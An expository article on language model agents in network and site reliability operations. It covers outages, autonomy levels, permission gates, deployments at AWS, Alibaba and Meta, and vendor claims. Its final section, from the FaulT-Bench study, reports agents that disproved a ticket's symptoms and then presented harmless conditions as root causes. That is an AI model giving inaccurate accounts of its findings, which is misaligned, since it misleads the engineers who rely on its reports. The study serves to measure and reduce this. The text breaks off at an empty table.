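# Language model agents in network and site reliability operations: risks, track record and safeguards

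## How networks and online services are operated, and where an agent fits in

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping an online service available, which includes answering alarms and repairing failures. Network operations is the same kind of work on the routers and links that carry the service's traffic. Engineers in both fields have long used scripts to automate routine steps. Companies now also use language model agents, which are language models that work through several steps by calling tools such as log searches, command lines and cloud interfaces. Some of these agents only read data and report on it, while others can change the running system. A mistaken change may cut off customers, so an agent's permissions and the checks made before its changes take effect matter a good deal.

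### An incident from alarm to review

In their survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) return several times to one everyday case, in which a service slows down after a routine release. Suppose the service is the checkout of an online shop. It consists of dozens of small programs, or microservices, that call one another over a network, and one of them, the payment service, was updated this morning.

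The shop's engineers have set a service level objective, a target such as 99% of checkout requests finishing within half a second. When too many requests miss it, monitoring software raises an alert and pages the on-call engineer, the person whose turn it is to respond. The slowdown is now an incident, an unplanned disruption or degradation that someone must investigate and end. *Incident Management Guide*, a primer on Google's practice by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, advises teams to set alerts on symptoms that customers notice, because measurements from inside a system are a poor guide to whether users are being harmed. The engineer therefore learns from the alert that checkout is slow, but not why.

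Next, the engineer triages the alarm by deciding whether it is genuine, how urgent it is, who should handle it, and which other alerts come from the same problem. A slow payment service, for example, can set off alarms in every program that waits for it.

To diagnose a problem, meaning to work out which component failed and why, the engineer turns to telemetry, the data that a running system emits. Metrics are numbers sampled over time, such as requests per second. They take few resources to collect, but quite different failures can produce the same curve. Logs are lines of text that each program writes as it runs. They are detailed, but their format varies. A trace follows one request from program to program and records the time it spent in each, though most systems keep traces for only a sample of requests. In the shop, the traces might show payments waiting for the database, and the logs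 might show that the new version opens a new database connection for every customer. The engineer can test this diagnosis by checking whether the delays began when that version was released.

Mitigation is an action that restores service, whether or not it removes the underlying cause. The engineer could return the payment service to its previous version (a rollback), switch off the new feature, or send traffic to another data centre, and leave the faulty code until the next day. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) studied 152 high-severity incidents in Microsoft Teams, and the figures here come from Satarin's 2023 talk of the same name about the study. Engineers ended 22.4% of the incidents by rollback and 21.1% by changing infrastructure, for example by adding capacity. They repaired code in 7.9% and configuration in 13.2%, so service came back without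 either repair in nearly four cases out of five. In about 30% of the incidents, mitigation was delayed even after engineers knew the cause, because documentation and procedures were poor or because someone had to carry out deployment steps by hand, so a faster diagnosis would not have removed that delay.

After the service recovers, the team writes a postmortem, an account of what happened and what should change. Crume and colleagues argue that it should be blameless, because blaming individuals teaches the organisation nothing about its systems. Researchers divide the process into slightly different phases. *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (2024) lists detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation, while *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) has no separate triage phase but includes the postmortem.

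### Why a small edit to a router can travel so far

The payment service's bad release harmed one shop, but a bad change to a router can harm other people's networks. A router forwards each packet of data towards its destination by looking up the address in a table, which it builds largely from neighbouring routers' announcements. Between companies, routers make these announcements using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each announcement is an offer to carry traffic for a block of addresses, called a prefix. The router's configuration is the text that sets which neighbours it connects to, which announcements it accepts and which it passes on. Neighbours act on the announcements they receive and may pass them to their own neighbours, so editing one line of a router's configuration can affect traffic in other networks.

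Herdes and Strickx (2026) published a real edit of this kind in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*. Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic for many others, no longer needed to send some traffic for its Bogotá data centre through Miami. Its automation therefore deleted nine lines from the configuration of a Miami router so that the router would announce fewer routes. Each line had restricted a rule for outgoing announcements to a list of Bogotá addresses. Without the list, the rule required only that a route be "internal". On this make of router, that word covers every route that the company's own routers have passed to one another, including routes first learned from outside networks. The rule then approved all of them, and the router offered to carry traffic for networks such as Meta's.

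Outside traffic congested the link between Miami and Atlanta, and Cloudflare's filters discarded about 12 gigabits per second of it at the peak. Automation had applied the change at 20:25 UTC. The network team began to investigate at 20:40, and an operator reversed the change by hand at 20:50. The deleted lines looked harmless, but the error was in the text that remained. A reviewer who reads only a diff, the list of lines added and removed, does not see that text.

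### What review, gradual release and rollback are for

Operators have three ordinary defences against changes like this, and the July 2022 outage at the Canadian carrier Rogers strained most of them at once. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) reports that staff tidying up configuration files deleted a filter from the routers that feed the core of the network. Routing information then flooded the core routers, which had no limit on how much they would accept, and they crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, including emergency calls, and restoring it took about 26 hours.

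Change review is meant to catch such an edit before it takes effect. A program or someone other than the author examines the change, and riskier changes get more scrutiny. Rogers initially rated its seven-phase upgrade "High" risk. The company's risk algorithm lowered the rating as the early phases went well, and by the sixth phase it was "Low", so the deletion did not require higher approval or laboratory testing. The five successful phases were poor evidence about the sixth, because the sixth removed a different safeguard.

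Gradual release limits the damage when review misses something. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* requires nonemergency rollouts to proceed in stages, each on a small fraction of traffic. Engineers at Google Cloud, who count new releases among the common sources of outages, use the term canarying for giving a new version to a few users before the rest. The aim is to limit the blast radius, which is how much of the system one wrong action can damage. Cloudflare (2026) credited gradual release in its account of an outage on February 20, 2026. A harmful change to customers' address settings went out in stages, and engineers reversed it before it reached everyone.

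Rollback returns a system to its state before a change. It works only if engineers know which change to undo and can still reach the equipment. Rogers had made several changes in the same maintenance window, and its staff could not tell which to reverse. They also could not reach the routers remotely, because their remote access ran over the network that had failed, as did their phones. They needed about 14 hours to find the cause. Even a prompt rollback can be incomplete. In the February outage, a software bug had removed the settings for some 300 of Cloudflare's customer prefixes, and engineers had to restore them by hand.

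### The record before agents

People and conventional automation caused large outages well before language models could run commands. In October 2021 all of Facebook's services went down together. Facebook (2021) attributed the outage to "a faulty configuration change" on the backbone routers that coordinate traffic between its data centres, and said the same fault had hit many of the internal tools its engineers needed for the repair. According to Communications of the ACM, the outage began with a bug in an audit tool. When the company's domain name servers, which translate names into network addresses, could no longer reach the data centres, they withdrew the BGP announcements for their own addresses. The servers were still running but could not be reached from the rest of the internet.

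Less spectacular incidents follow a similar pattern. In the Teams study, code bugs accounted for 27.0% of the high-severity incidents and configuration bugs for 12.5%. Later work on agents often quotes the combined figure of 39.5%. The rest were failed dependencies (16.4%), infrastructure (15.8%), deployment errors (13.2%), database or network faults (10.5%) and authentication failures (4.6%). Deployment errors also arise when somebody changes the system, so 39.5% may understate the share of incidents that changes cause. Engineers fixed 47% of the configuration bugs by rollback, which suggests that many of those bugs had been introduced recently. The sample is limited, as Satarin noted, because it covers one product and excludes about 35% of incidents, which lacked a complete postmortem.

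Surveys of data centre operators show a similar pattern. In *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), 41% of 122 respondents named configuration or change management failure among the most common causes of their major network outages. It was still the leading answer, although down nine percentage points from a year earlier. In the same survey, 92% of 220 respondents thought human error had contributed at least a little to their significant outages.

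Engineers also make many mistakes, so an agent's mistakes should be compared with theirs. These figures are not enough to make that comparison, because they divide outages by cause without counting the changes that went well, and so give no error rate per change.

### How an agent differs from a script

A script follows steps fixed in advance, so its author can list everything it could do. For example, a script might restart the payment service whenever the service's memory use passes 90%, whether or not memory is the problem.

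The earliest language model aids took no steps to investigate an incident. *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*, by Wang, Bansal and colleagues, describes a Microsoft experiment on more than 40,000 incidents in which models of the GPT-3 generation suggested a probable cause and a remedy. The models received only each incident's title and summary and could not look anything up. More than 70% of the on-call engineers rated the suggestions at three or better out of five for usefulness.

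An agent can investigate a fault that nobody foresaw. It works in a loop, a common form of which is called ReAct, for reasoning and acting. The model reads what it has so far, reasons about what to find out next, and requests a tool call. Ordinary software runs the call and returns the output, and the loop repeats. In the shop example, an agent might begin by listing recent releases, see the new payment version, ask for traces from before and after it, notice the wait for the database, and then search the payment logs for connection errors. If the traces had looked normal, it would have searched elsewhere. Because the agent chooses each step based on what it has found, nobody can list its steps beforehand, and a misleading log line can lead it to investigate the wrong cause.

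Bilal and colleagues write the record of such a run as an evidence trace,

$$E = ((\tau_1, y_1), \dots, (\tau_n, y_n)),$$

where each $\tau_i$ is a tool call with its arguments and each $y_i$ is the output that came back. A reviewer can then see which evidence the agent gathered before it reached a conclusion. Their design for the loop surrounds the model with checks that the model does not control. Before each call, software confirms that the tool is on the agent's permitted list and that the agent has not used up its budget of calls, text and time. A call that would change the system must also pass a gate, a check or approval that the agent cannot skip. If anything fails, the agent stops and hands the incident to a person along with the trace. This is a proposed procedure and not a system that the survey tested, and it has a gap that its designers point out: an agent that keeps producing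 empty or repeated plans, without drawing on a budget or setting off a stop rule, may never finish.

What such a loop can do depends on its tools. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a test in which agents look after a live application, gave each agent 19 tools. Some only read alerts, metrics, logs, traces, the map of services and the deployed source code. Others restart a service, add capacity, roll back a release, edit configuration or deploy a patch. The test compared a ReAct agent with these tools to a rule-based runbook that used no language model.

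### Levels of autonomy

Bilal and colleagues define an agent's autonomy by its permissions. In simplified notation, level $k$ is a triple,

$$A_k = (R_k, W_k, G_k),$$

in which $R_k$ is the set of read tools, which inspect the system, $W_k$ the set of write tools, which can lead to a change in it, and $G_k$ the set of gates. The model does not appear in the formula. One and the same model can sit at any level, depending on what its operator connects it to.

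The survey names four levels. A copilot searches and summarises. An analyst also has read-only access, but it pursues several hypotheses and delivers a diagnosis. A planner–executor drafts changes and may apply a limited set of them, and a closed-loop controller acts continuously without waiting for a person. The survey also separates write tools that propose changes from those that execute them, since a system may be able to draft a change but not apply it. This distinction matters in practice, so the table below, which applies the scheme to the slow checkout, gives the proposer its own row. The copilot and the analyst share the first row.

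| Arrangement | Read tools | Write tools | Gates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant | Logs, metrics, traces, release history | None | Removal of sensitive data, duty to cite tool output, limits on use | Reports that the slowdown began with the new payment version and cites the log lines |
| Proposer of changes | The same | Can draft a change, cannot apply it | Policy checks on the draft; an engineer decides and applies it | Drafts the command that would restore the previous version |
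| Executor with approval | The same | A short list of permitted actions | Policy checks, an engineer's approval, staged release, a prepared rollback | Restores the previous version after approval, on a small share of traffic first |
| Unattended controller | Continuous telemetry | Actions within a narrow, fixed range | Hard limits on actions, constant monitoring, automatic rollback, periodic audits | Restores the previous version by itself whenever a release slows checkout |

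Under this definition, an instruction in the agent's prompt to change nothing is not a gate, because the agent could disregard it. The definition also means that an agent with an unrestricted command line has write access, even if its operator intends it only to read. This is one reason Bilal and colleagues advise against broad command-line access as a default.

Most published systems are at the cautious end of the range. Of the 13 operational systems the survey classified, one was a copilot, seven were analysts and five were planner–executors. None demonstrated broad closed-loop control with independent safeguards, and no evaluation covered the full chain from proposal through independent checking and execution to rollback. The search ran to August 28, 2026, and could not include agents that companies use but have not publicly described.

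## What deployed agents do and what their operators report

Companies that run agents on live systems mostly let them read telemetry and write up what they find, and leave the repair to an engineer. Their published results usually cover speed, and less often whether the diagnosis was right. Nearly all of these results come from the organisation that built, uses or sells the agent.

### A triage agent at Amazon

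Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a coding assistant called Kiro, which passes users' requests to language models from several developers. The team that runs this traffic uses an agent to triage its alarms, as Somarouthu (2026) describes from inside the team in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*. A fall in availability might come from a capacity shortage, a fraud attack, a bad release or a badly tuned alarm, and the evidence for each is in different logs and accounts.

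Alarms open tickets. A dispatcher program watches the ticket queues and starts a separate agent session for each ticket. The session reaches AWS accounts, logs, release pipelines, code reviews and Slack through adapters that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common format for giving models tools. The strongest model available leads the investigation, while cheaper and faster ones run searches in parallel. When a judgement is uncertain, the session asks models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree. The team treats the choice of model as a setting, so its results can't be attributed to any one model.

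The agent also has 107 playbooks, which the team calls skills, each a text file on how to handle one situation. The agent keeps only an index of them in its prompt and opens the full playbook when a ticket matches. According to Somarouthu, putting all the instructions into the prompt stops working at about the tenth playbook, because the prompt fills up with advice about alarms that did not fire.

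Somarouthu's main example began at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when an alarm fired because one model's answers were stalling partway through. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, the agent had posted a diagnosis on the ticket, with each claim linked to the query behind it. It reported that customers were affected and that the cause was either a production bug or capacity scaling. This was useful at that hour, but the agent had not determined what failed or why. The on-call engineer then had to decide whether to escalate the problem or deal with the bug. Somarouthu compares the agent's time only with a human investigation that would not yet have started, and nobody measured how long an engineer would have taken.

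A case from the week before better shows what the agent adds. An alarm on another new model looked like a general shortage of capacity. The agent matched every error to the record of where its request had gone and found that 96.5% came from two of the service's isolated groups of servers. This pointed to uneven quotas and exposed a hidden bug in a system that the service depends on. An engineer could have done the same matching, but probably not across dozens of accounts in the middle of a weekend night. Somarouthu also writes that the other groups had no errors, which leaves the remaining 3.5% unexplained.

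The agent's AWS accounts are read-only, and 96.9% of its tool calls are reads. That percentage is a poor measure of risk, because a single harmful write would barely change it. Outside production, the agent posts to tickets, drafts new playbooks and corrects documentation that misled it. The team does not let it repair the service. An engineer decides what to do about each diagnosis, and people review the playbooks it drafts.

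The agent's read-only accounts prevent it from changing production, but errors in its memory can still send investigations in the wrong direction. When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction as a lesson and inserts it into every later session, so a bad lesson can mislead all of them. Somarouthu reports that this lesson-capture pipeline once accepted whatever text was pending. Closed tickets carry a similar risk, because the system condenses them into an archive that later sessions search first.

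### Whether faster advice shortens incidents

Another AWS team studied whether an advisory agent helps engineers resolve tickets faster. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, followed an online data reporting service and its eight on-call engineers for 17 weeks. Their agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, read each new ticket, searched logs and the team's runbooks (its written procedures), and posted advice, but could not carry it out. In the second half of the study, the agent also compared its first comment with how engineers had resolved the ticket, and suggested edits to the runbooks.

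The first comment arrived after a median of 36 seconds, at an average cost of 1.2 cents per incident. Resolution times did not clearly improve. D'Antonio and Xie saw them fall after the third week, but the fall did not last. Based on their weekly tables, alarm tickets took an average of about 4.2 days to resolve in the first eight weeks and 4.7 days in the next nine. The average for tickets opened by customers rose from about 7.8 days to 9.6, but there were only 29 of those.

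These numbers do not show whether the agent helped, because it handled every ticket and there was no group without it for comparison. The 232 incidents in the study are tickets, and one incident can open several. Resolution time also depends on much besides diagnosis. If a ticket stays open for four days because the fix is queued, advice within a minute may make little difference to the total. D'Antonio and Xie wrote that they would rather have measured the time to diagnosis, which their ticketing system did not record.

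The runbooks grew by 23% in the first eight weeks, from 61,392 words to 75,662, but this was before the agent began to suggest edits. In review meetings, the engineers praised the system and wanted to keep it. Their praise is decent evidence that they found it convenient, but weaker evidence that it shortened incidents.

An April report from CNCF (2026), a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software, describes an engineering team that used to spend 15 to 20 minutes on a first look at every alert. The team now has HolmesGPT, an open-source agent, do this and post its findings in the alert's Slack thread. If a program restarts unexpectedly, the agent might read its exit code, then its logs, then the load on the processor. The agent has less information about some of the team's workloads, which have no central logs or traces. Any estimate of the time saved should subtract the time engineers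 now spend checking the agent's findings. Checking matters because an agent that reads logs quickly may still misdiagnose the problem. Palcuie (2026), in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, reports from Anthropic's own incidents that Claude excels at searching logs but struggles to tell causes from correlations.

### Agents in the networks of ByteDance, Meta and Alibaba

Three large internet companies have published papers on systems they use in their own networks. The oldest paper, *NetAssistant* (Wang, Abhashkumar and colleagues, 2024), describes a dialogue system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. It was meant to relieve on-call network engineers, who spent a lot of time answering requests from people whose programs use the company's data centre networks. When one of these people asked a diagnosis question, the system identified the kind of diagnosis they wanted and ran a workflow that engineers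 had written beforehand. NetAssistant was therefore closer to a script with a conversational front end than to the agents of 2025 and 2026.

Meta's Confucius has a wider scope. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a framework on which engineers build applications for managing Meta's network. It represents a job as a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps with arrows showing which must come before which, and no loops. Several language model agents plan and carry out the steps using Meta's existing management tools. The framework also connects to Meta's existing network validation methods and adds its own checks for regressions, in which something that used to work stops working.

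At publication, Confucius had been in operation for two years and had more than 60 applications. This adoption suggests that Meta's engineers found the framework worth building on, but it does not show that the applications give correct answers. The paper's abstract reports neither an accuracy rate nor time saved.

Much better measurements are available for Alibaba Cloud's BiAn. *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which was built to find which network device has failed. Fixed rules already repair about nine in ten anomalies in Alibaba's network automatically. Operators handle the rest, 202 in a typical week, and each incident generates an average of 26.4 megabytes of alerts.

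Monitoring software first picks six suspect devices. BiAn reads the alerts about each one from 11 monitoring tools. Small models summarise the alerts and check every device for seven kinds of anomaly, such as congestion or a link that keeps dropping and returning. A larger model then gives each device a failure score, and the scores add up to 1. To decide whether one suspect stands out clearly enough, BiAn calculates the entropy of the scores,

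$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the score of device $i$. Entropy is low when one device has nearly all of the score and high when several devices share it. Below a threshold of 0.75 BiAn stops and reports its ranking. Otherwise it drops the least suspicious devices and scores the others again, this time with a map of their connections and a timeline of events. Stopping early on the easier cases cut the total processing time by 30% and reduced accuracy by 0.5%.

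Language models can give different answers to the same question, so BiAn runs the second round three times and averages each device's rank rather than its score. For example, one device might score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 in the three runs, and another 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. Their average scores are 0.43 and 0.47, so the one odd run would put the second device on top. With average ranks of 1.33 and 1.67, the first device stays on top, as it was in two of the three runs.

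BiAn gives operators a ranked list with explanations and cannot change any device. In an early version, the developers let the models plan the analysis freely, but the models repeated actions, failed to stop or accumulated too much text. The developers then gave BiAn a fixed sequence of steps, modelled on how operators work.

The developers tested BiAn's accuracy on 357 non-trivial incidents from 17 months of records. Operators had confirmed the faulty device in each one in a later review. BiAn, running on Qwen2.5 models, ranked that device first in 95.5% of cases. Hot Device, a tool Alibaba already used that picks the device with the most alerts, was right in 86.3%. Most of the gain came from the steps after the first stage, which scored 87.2% alone. The choice of model mattered less. When four other 2024 models replaced Qwen2.5, the final scores ranged from 93.2% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) to 95.7%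 (Llama 3.1). All of these models are now old, and newer ones might not need such a rigid procedure.

The developers measured the time savings on live incidents over ten months. While the on-call operators worked as usual, an additional "shadow" operator investigated the same incident with BiAn. Operators with BiAn took 20.5% less time on average to identify the cause and the faulty device, and 55.2% less for high-risk incidents. This comparison is the closest to a controlled trial among the deployments here, but the developers matched operators by experience as best they could instead of assigning them at random, and they don't report how many incidents the savings are based on. The savings also apply only to the investigation, and the repair takes about two more minutes with or without BiAn.

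BiAn saved the most time in high-risk incidents, where it halved the investigation time, but it was also least accurate in them. Its accuracy fell below 90% because many things go wrong at once in these incidents and the alerts contain more noise. As a result, operators will start from the wrong device in at least one high-risk incident in ten. The developers consider this tolerable because the right device is usually second or third on BiAn's list and most mitigations do little harm when an operator applies them to the wrong device. BiAn also assumes that only one device has failed, and it cannot find faults that set off no alerts.

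One example in the paper overstates BiAn's speed advantage. The developers replayed an old incident and compared the 28 seconds BiAn took to name the faulty router with the 22 minutes the operators had needed. According to the incident log, however, the operators had identified the router after about 19 minutes and spent the rest of the time confirming the fault and isolating the router, which BiAn did not do. BiAn was still much faster at identifying the router.

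Microsoft describes a similar division of labour for Network Copilot, an assistant its employees built for the company's own network. The assistant collects information and helps spot problems, and engineers take action. *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) cites NetAssistant, BiAn and Confucius as evidence that very large companies already use language models in production networks, but says that fear of an outage from a wrong output still limits adoption.

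### What vendors claim for their products

Companies that sell agents publish more impressive numbers and explain them less. NetBrain (2026), which makes network automation software, reports that its Deep Diagnosis product has a success rate of over 98% on "traditional networks". The rate comes from an internal benchmark that excludes hybrid environments, cloud environments and those that use Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. NetBrain publishes the rate without the number of test cases or a definition of success. The rate may not apply to the many customers who run at least part of their systems in the excluded environments.

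Augment Code reports that its incident investigator cut the effort its own engineers spend on investigations by roughly 81%. A vendor's staff know the product unusually well, and the percentage doesn't show whether they timed the work or estimated it. Less effort also doesn't mean that the conclusions were right, because an engineer who accepts a wrong diagnosis without checking it spends less time too.

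AWS sells DevOps Agent, which it describes as a product that investigates incidents, identifies likely causes and recommends mitigations. In a separate walkthrough, AWS shows how a customer can turn such a recommendation into a proposed repair. The mitigation plan goes to Kiro's command-line version, which edits the application's code or its infrastructure template and proposes the changes in a pull request. After a developer approves and merges the request, the normal release pipeline applies the changes. Customers can copy this design, but the walkthrough is not evidence of how often the repairs are right.

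LaunchDarkly, which sells software for switching features on and off, uses a comparable chain of three agents to take its own alerts to an open pull request without routine human involvement. The first agent writes a plan and the second reviews it. If the plan passes, the third opens a pull request with a limited fix and tags the on-call engineer. The review is useful, but the second agent may share the first one's mistaken assumptions if both read the same misleading log.

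In December 2026, NeuBird launched Incident Command at an AWS conference. The company has its agent act as incident commander, the person who directs the response, and call in people when it needs their judgement. In an interview reported in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026), the company's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, said that a very large technology company had needed a week to distribute a security patch and that the agent can cut this to seconds.

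Ramakrishnan did not name the customer or give a number of patches, and described what the agent can do without giving any record of what it has done. Ramakrishnan also said in the interview that the agent rolls out patches under the customer's own policies, approvals and gates, which is hard to reconcile with the claimed speed. A person cannot review a patch in milliseconds, and staged releases are deliberately slow because problems take time to appear. Either the claimed time excludes these steps or the customer has removed them. The broadcaster that conducted the interview is a paid media partner of the conference and says that sponsors have no editorial control.

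### Telecom operators and the question of proof

Telephone and broadband companies have their own scale for automation, from the industry association TM Forum. It goes from Level 0, where people do everything by hand, to Level 5, where the network runs itself. *Network Management Agent Concept* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body in July, places today's operators typically at Level 2 or 3, with automation that follows policies set by people and mostly reacts to events. The draft argues that to reach Level 4, a network must continuously check that it is delivering what the operator wants and correct itself when it is not.

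TM Forum's levels grade a network's operations, whereas those defined by Bilal and colleagues grade an agent's permissions, so an operator could move up TM Forum's scale using conventional automation alone. The American operator Verizon shows why the two scales are easy to confuse. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that Verizon will install a controller from the equipment maker Ericsson across its national radio network. Verizon has already used the controller to run an in-house program that removes manual steps when home broadband connections move between types of radio technology. The program acts on a live network, but TelecomTV does not describe it as a language model, and software of this kind often is not one.

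TM Forum's *How multi agent AI is transforming network fault repair* describes a proof of concept in which several language model agents handle faults in China Mobile's transport network. The time to locate a fibre break fell from two hours to two minutes, and the time to restore a batch of 100 services fell from two hours to 20 minutes. TM Forum also reports that interruptions became 83% shorter, but this may be the same result, since a fall from 120 minutes to 20 is also 83%. It is unclear how many faults these figures cover. The projected annual saving of 180 million yuan assumes that China Mobile will use the system in all its provincial networks.

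Operators keep a person in the loop where a mistake would do the most damage. *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, published in 2025 by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes a case in which an agent plans how to handle a fault and prepares the calls to other systems, but someone must confirm before it changes the configuration of an important device. According to the description, this will "ensure 100% accuracy". No human check can do that, because people also make mistakes. Rogers' staff, for example, brought down their network by deleting a filter, with no agent involved.

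Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, wrote in November that telecom agents now analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, and that the industry wants them eventually to decide and act alone. TM Forum's response is to "turn trust into proof". An operator would need to prove what an agent did, why it did it and whether it stayed within its limits. Records of tool calls can supply much of the evidence for what the agent did and whether it stayed within its limits, if the agent cannot alter them. Proving why it acted is harder, because a model's explanation of its own decision may be wrong even when the record of its actions is complete.

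### How much has a comparison behind it, and how far agents may go

The table lists the evidence for the main results. In every row, employees of the company that built, uses or sells the system made the measurements. The BiAn and Confucius papers passed peer review at a scientific conference, but peer reviewers do not normally repeat measurements inside a company's network.

| System | Published result | Number of cases | Comparison |
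|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro team's triage agent | Diagnosis after 13 min 35 s | One incident | No measured human time |
| AWS reporting service's agent | First comment after a median of 36 s, no lasting fall in resolution time | 232 tickets | None without the agent |
| BiAn, accuracy | Right device first in 95.5% of cases | 357 incidents | Existing tool, 86.3% |
| BiAn, speed | Investigation 20.5% shorter | Not given with the result | Operators without BiAn |
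| Confucius | Over 60 applications | Not applicable | None |
| NetBrain Deep Diagnosis | Success rate over 98% | Not given with the result | None given |
| Augment Code's investigator | About 81% less effort | Not given with the result | Earlier effort, method not given |
| NeuBird Incident Command | A week's patching in seconds | One unnamed company | That company's earlier process |
| China Mobile's agents | Fibre break located in 2 min | Not given with the result | Earlier time of 2 hours |

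Only four of the arrangements described above clearly go beyond reading and advising. AWS's DevOps Agent walkthrough and LaunchDarkly's chain end in a pull request, so the agents draft a change but do not apply it. In the ITU case, an agent can change important devices after a person confirms, and NeuBird's product, according to its president, can roll out patches within limits the customer sets. The descriptions of Confucius and of China Mobile's agents do not make clear who carries out the final step. None of the results in the table is a success rate for changes an agent made to a live system.

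## How agents report faults that do not exist or accept false evidence

All 357 incidents in Alibaba's test of BiAn involved a device that had failed. BiAn could not have answered that nothing was wrong, because its six suspects' failure scores always add up to 1 and one device always ranks first. But on-call engineers also receive complaints about networks that are working properly, and an agent that cannot recognise such a complaint will send them to repair healthy equipment. This mistake is called a false diagnosis, as is naming a cause that the evidence does not support.

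### From a complaint to a false cause

*FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on mistaken complaints. In one ticket, users in an office called Location C report that their default gateway, the router through which their computers reach everything outside the office, "drops out for a few seconds at random". They suspect that the router's connection to their office is flapping (repeatedly going down and coming back) and ask for confirmation of the fault. But the network is healthy. A computer in the office reaches the gateway without losing a packet, and the connection is stable.

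A ticket reports a fault, so an agent that takes it at face value looks for the cause without first checking whether the fault exists. Its early steps may still be sound. For example, it might send test packets to the gateway, receive every reply, and then find no interruptions in the connection record. Tseng and colleagues report that the agents they tested disproved the symptoms in the tickets, then kept probing until they found a real but harmless condition and presented it as the root cause.

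The paper does not include an agent's run on the gateway ticket, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose the agent finds a rule that the network's designers added on purpose to stop computers in Location C from reaching another office. The agent has command output proving that the rule exists, and the rule affects the office that complained. Nothing connects the rule to a gateway that disappears for a few seconds, but a report that quotes the output and recommends deleting the rule would look careful. An engineer who followed the recommendation would allow traffic that the designers meant to block. Most working networks contain some oddities like this, so the longer an agent searches, the more likely it is to find one.

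The gateway ticket is also harder than it looks, because the users describe random interruptions of a few seconds, and a successful test now does not prove that the gateway was answering an hour ago. The researchers know that the network is healthy because they built it and injected no fault. On a real network, the best answer might be that the fault did not recur during the tests and that someone should monitor the gateway. FaulT-Bench makes agents answer yes or no on whether an anomaly exists, which makes that answer hard to give. An agent that names a specific cause is still wrong, because it has no evidence for one.

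### False diagnosis rates on healthy networks

Tseng and colleagues built 200 scenarios on eight emulated networks of 4 to 32 devices, which run real routing software on virtual hardware and cabling. In 80 scenarios, the researchers injected a fault and wrote a ticket that accurately described its symptoms. In another 24, the ticket blamed a healthy device for a real fault, and in 24 more it gave the wrong cause. The remaining 72 tickets reported a fault on a healthy network. NIKA, the earlier test that supplied three of the networks, included a fault in every scenario, so it did not penalize agents for always reporting one.

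The researchers compared three agents, each with the same 22 tools and a limit of 20 turns. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing added. SADE ran on the same model but also had playbooks for different families of faults and some helper scripts. The third was a plain ReAct loop on GPT-5. Another model, GPT-5 mini, acted as judge and compared each diagnosis with the known truth. The outcome score was

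$$S = 0.7\,a + 0.3\,e,$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of the diagnosis and $e$ the quality of the explanation, both between 0 and 1. A fully correct diagnosis therefore scores at least 0.7, and a completely wrong one at most 0.3, however well the agent explains it.

The agents nearly always found real faults. Their mean score was 0.932 with accurate tickets, 0.957 when the ticket named a healthy device as faulty and 0.911 when it gave the wrong cause. A real fault leaves evidence, such as a stopped program or a missing route, and the agents relied on that evidence over the ticket. The mean fell to 0.820 on healthy networks. The table shows how the runs on healthy networks ended, with three runs per ticket for each agent.

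| Agent | Runs | Reported a fault | Gave no answer | Found no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADE (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 216 | 51 | 6 | 159 |
| ReAct (GPT-5) | 216 | 33 | 7 | 176 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 216 | 21 | 18 | 177 |

Among runs that gave an answer, the false diagnosis rate was 24% for SADE, 16% for ReAct and 11% for Claude Code. Claude Code looks clearly better than ReAct by this measure, but the two agents correctly cleared the network almost equally often, and Claude Code ran out of turns more often. An unanswered ticket wastes money and time, but it does not lead an engineer to the wrong device.

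SADE and Claude Code use the same model, so SADE's extra false diagnoses probably come from its playbooks and scripts. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the playbooks help SADE locate real faults but also give it more possible faults to report on a healthy network. Their scores support only the second part, because Claude Code without playbooks also did better on real faults (0.942 against SADE's 0.912 with accurate tickets). The judge rated SADE's reasoning on healthy networks the highest of the three, so its investigations were not careless. The researchers think the agents lack a criterion for deciding that the evidence shows no fault. Teams like the one at Amazon whose triage agent has 107 playbooks could test each new playbook on healthy systems as well as broken ones.

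The harm from a 24% rate depends on how many tickets are mistaken. Suppose an agent finds every real fault and also reports one on 24% of healthy networks. If 100 of 1,000 tickets are mistaken, 24 of its 924 reported faults will be false. If 500 are mistaken, 120 of 620 will be false, or nearly one in five. FaulT-Bench does not measure how often real tickets are mistaken, because the researchers wrote its tickets themselves. Real help-desk tickets are hard to obtain for research.

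### How the wording of a ticket changes the answer

The researchers also rewrote each of the 72 false complaints in five ways and left the networks unchanged. In the "novice" version of the gateway ticket, the reporter apologizes and suggests no cause. In the "naive" version, the reporter is equally non-technical but insists that the router port is failing and demands a repair. The other three versions change the reporter's confidence or remove details such as network addresses and device names. Each agent saw every rewritten ticket twice.

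| Version of the false complaint | Mean outcome score | False diagnoses, share of answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
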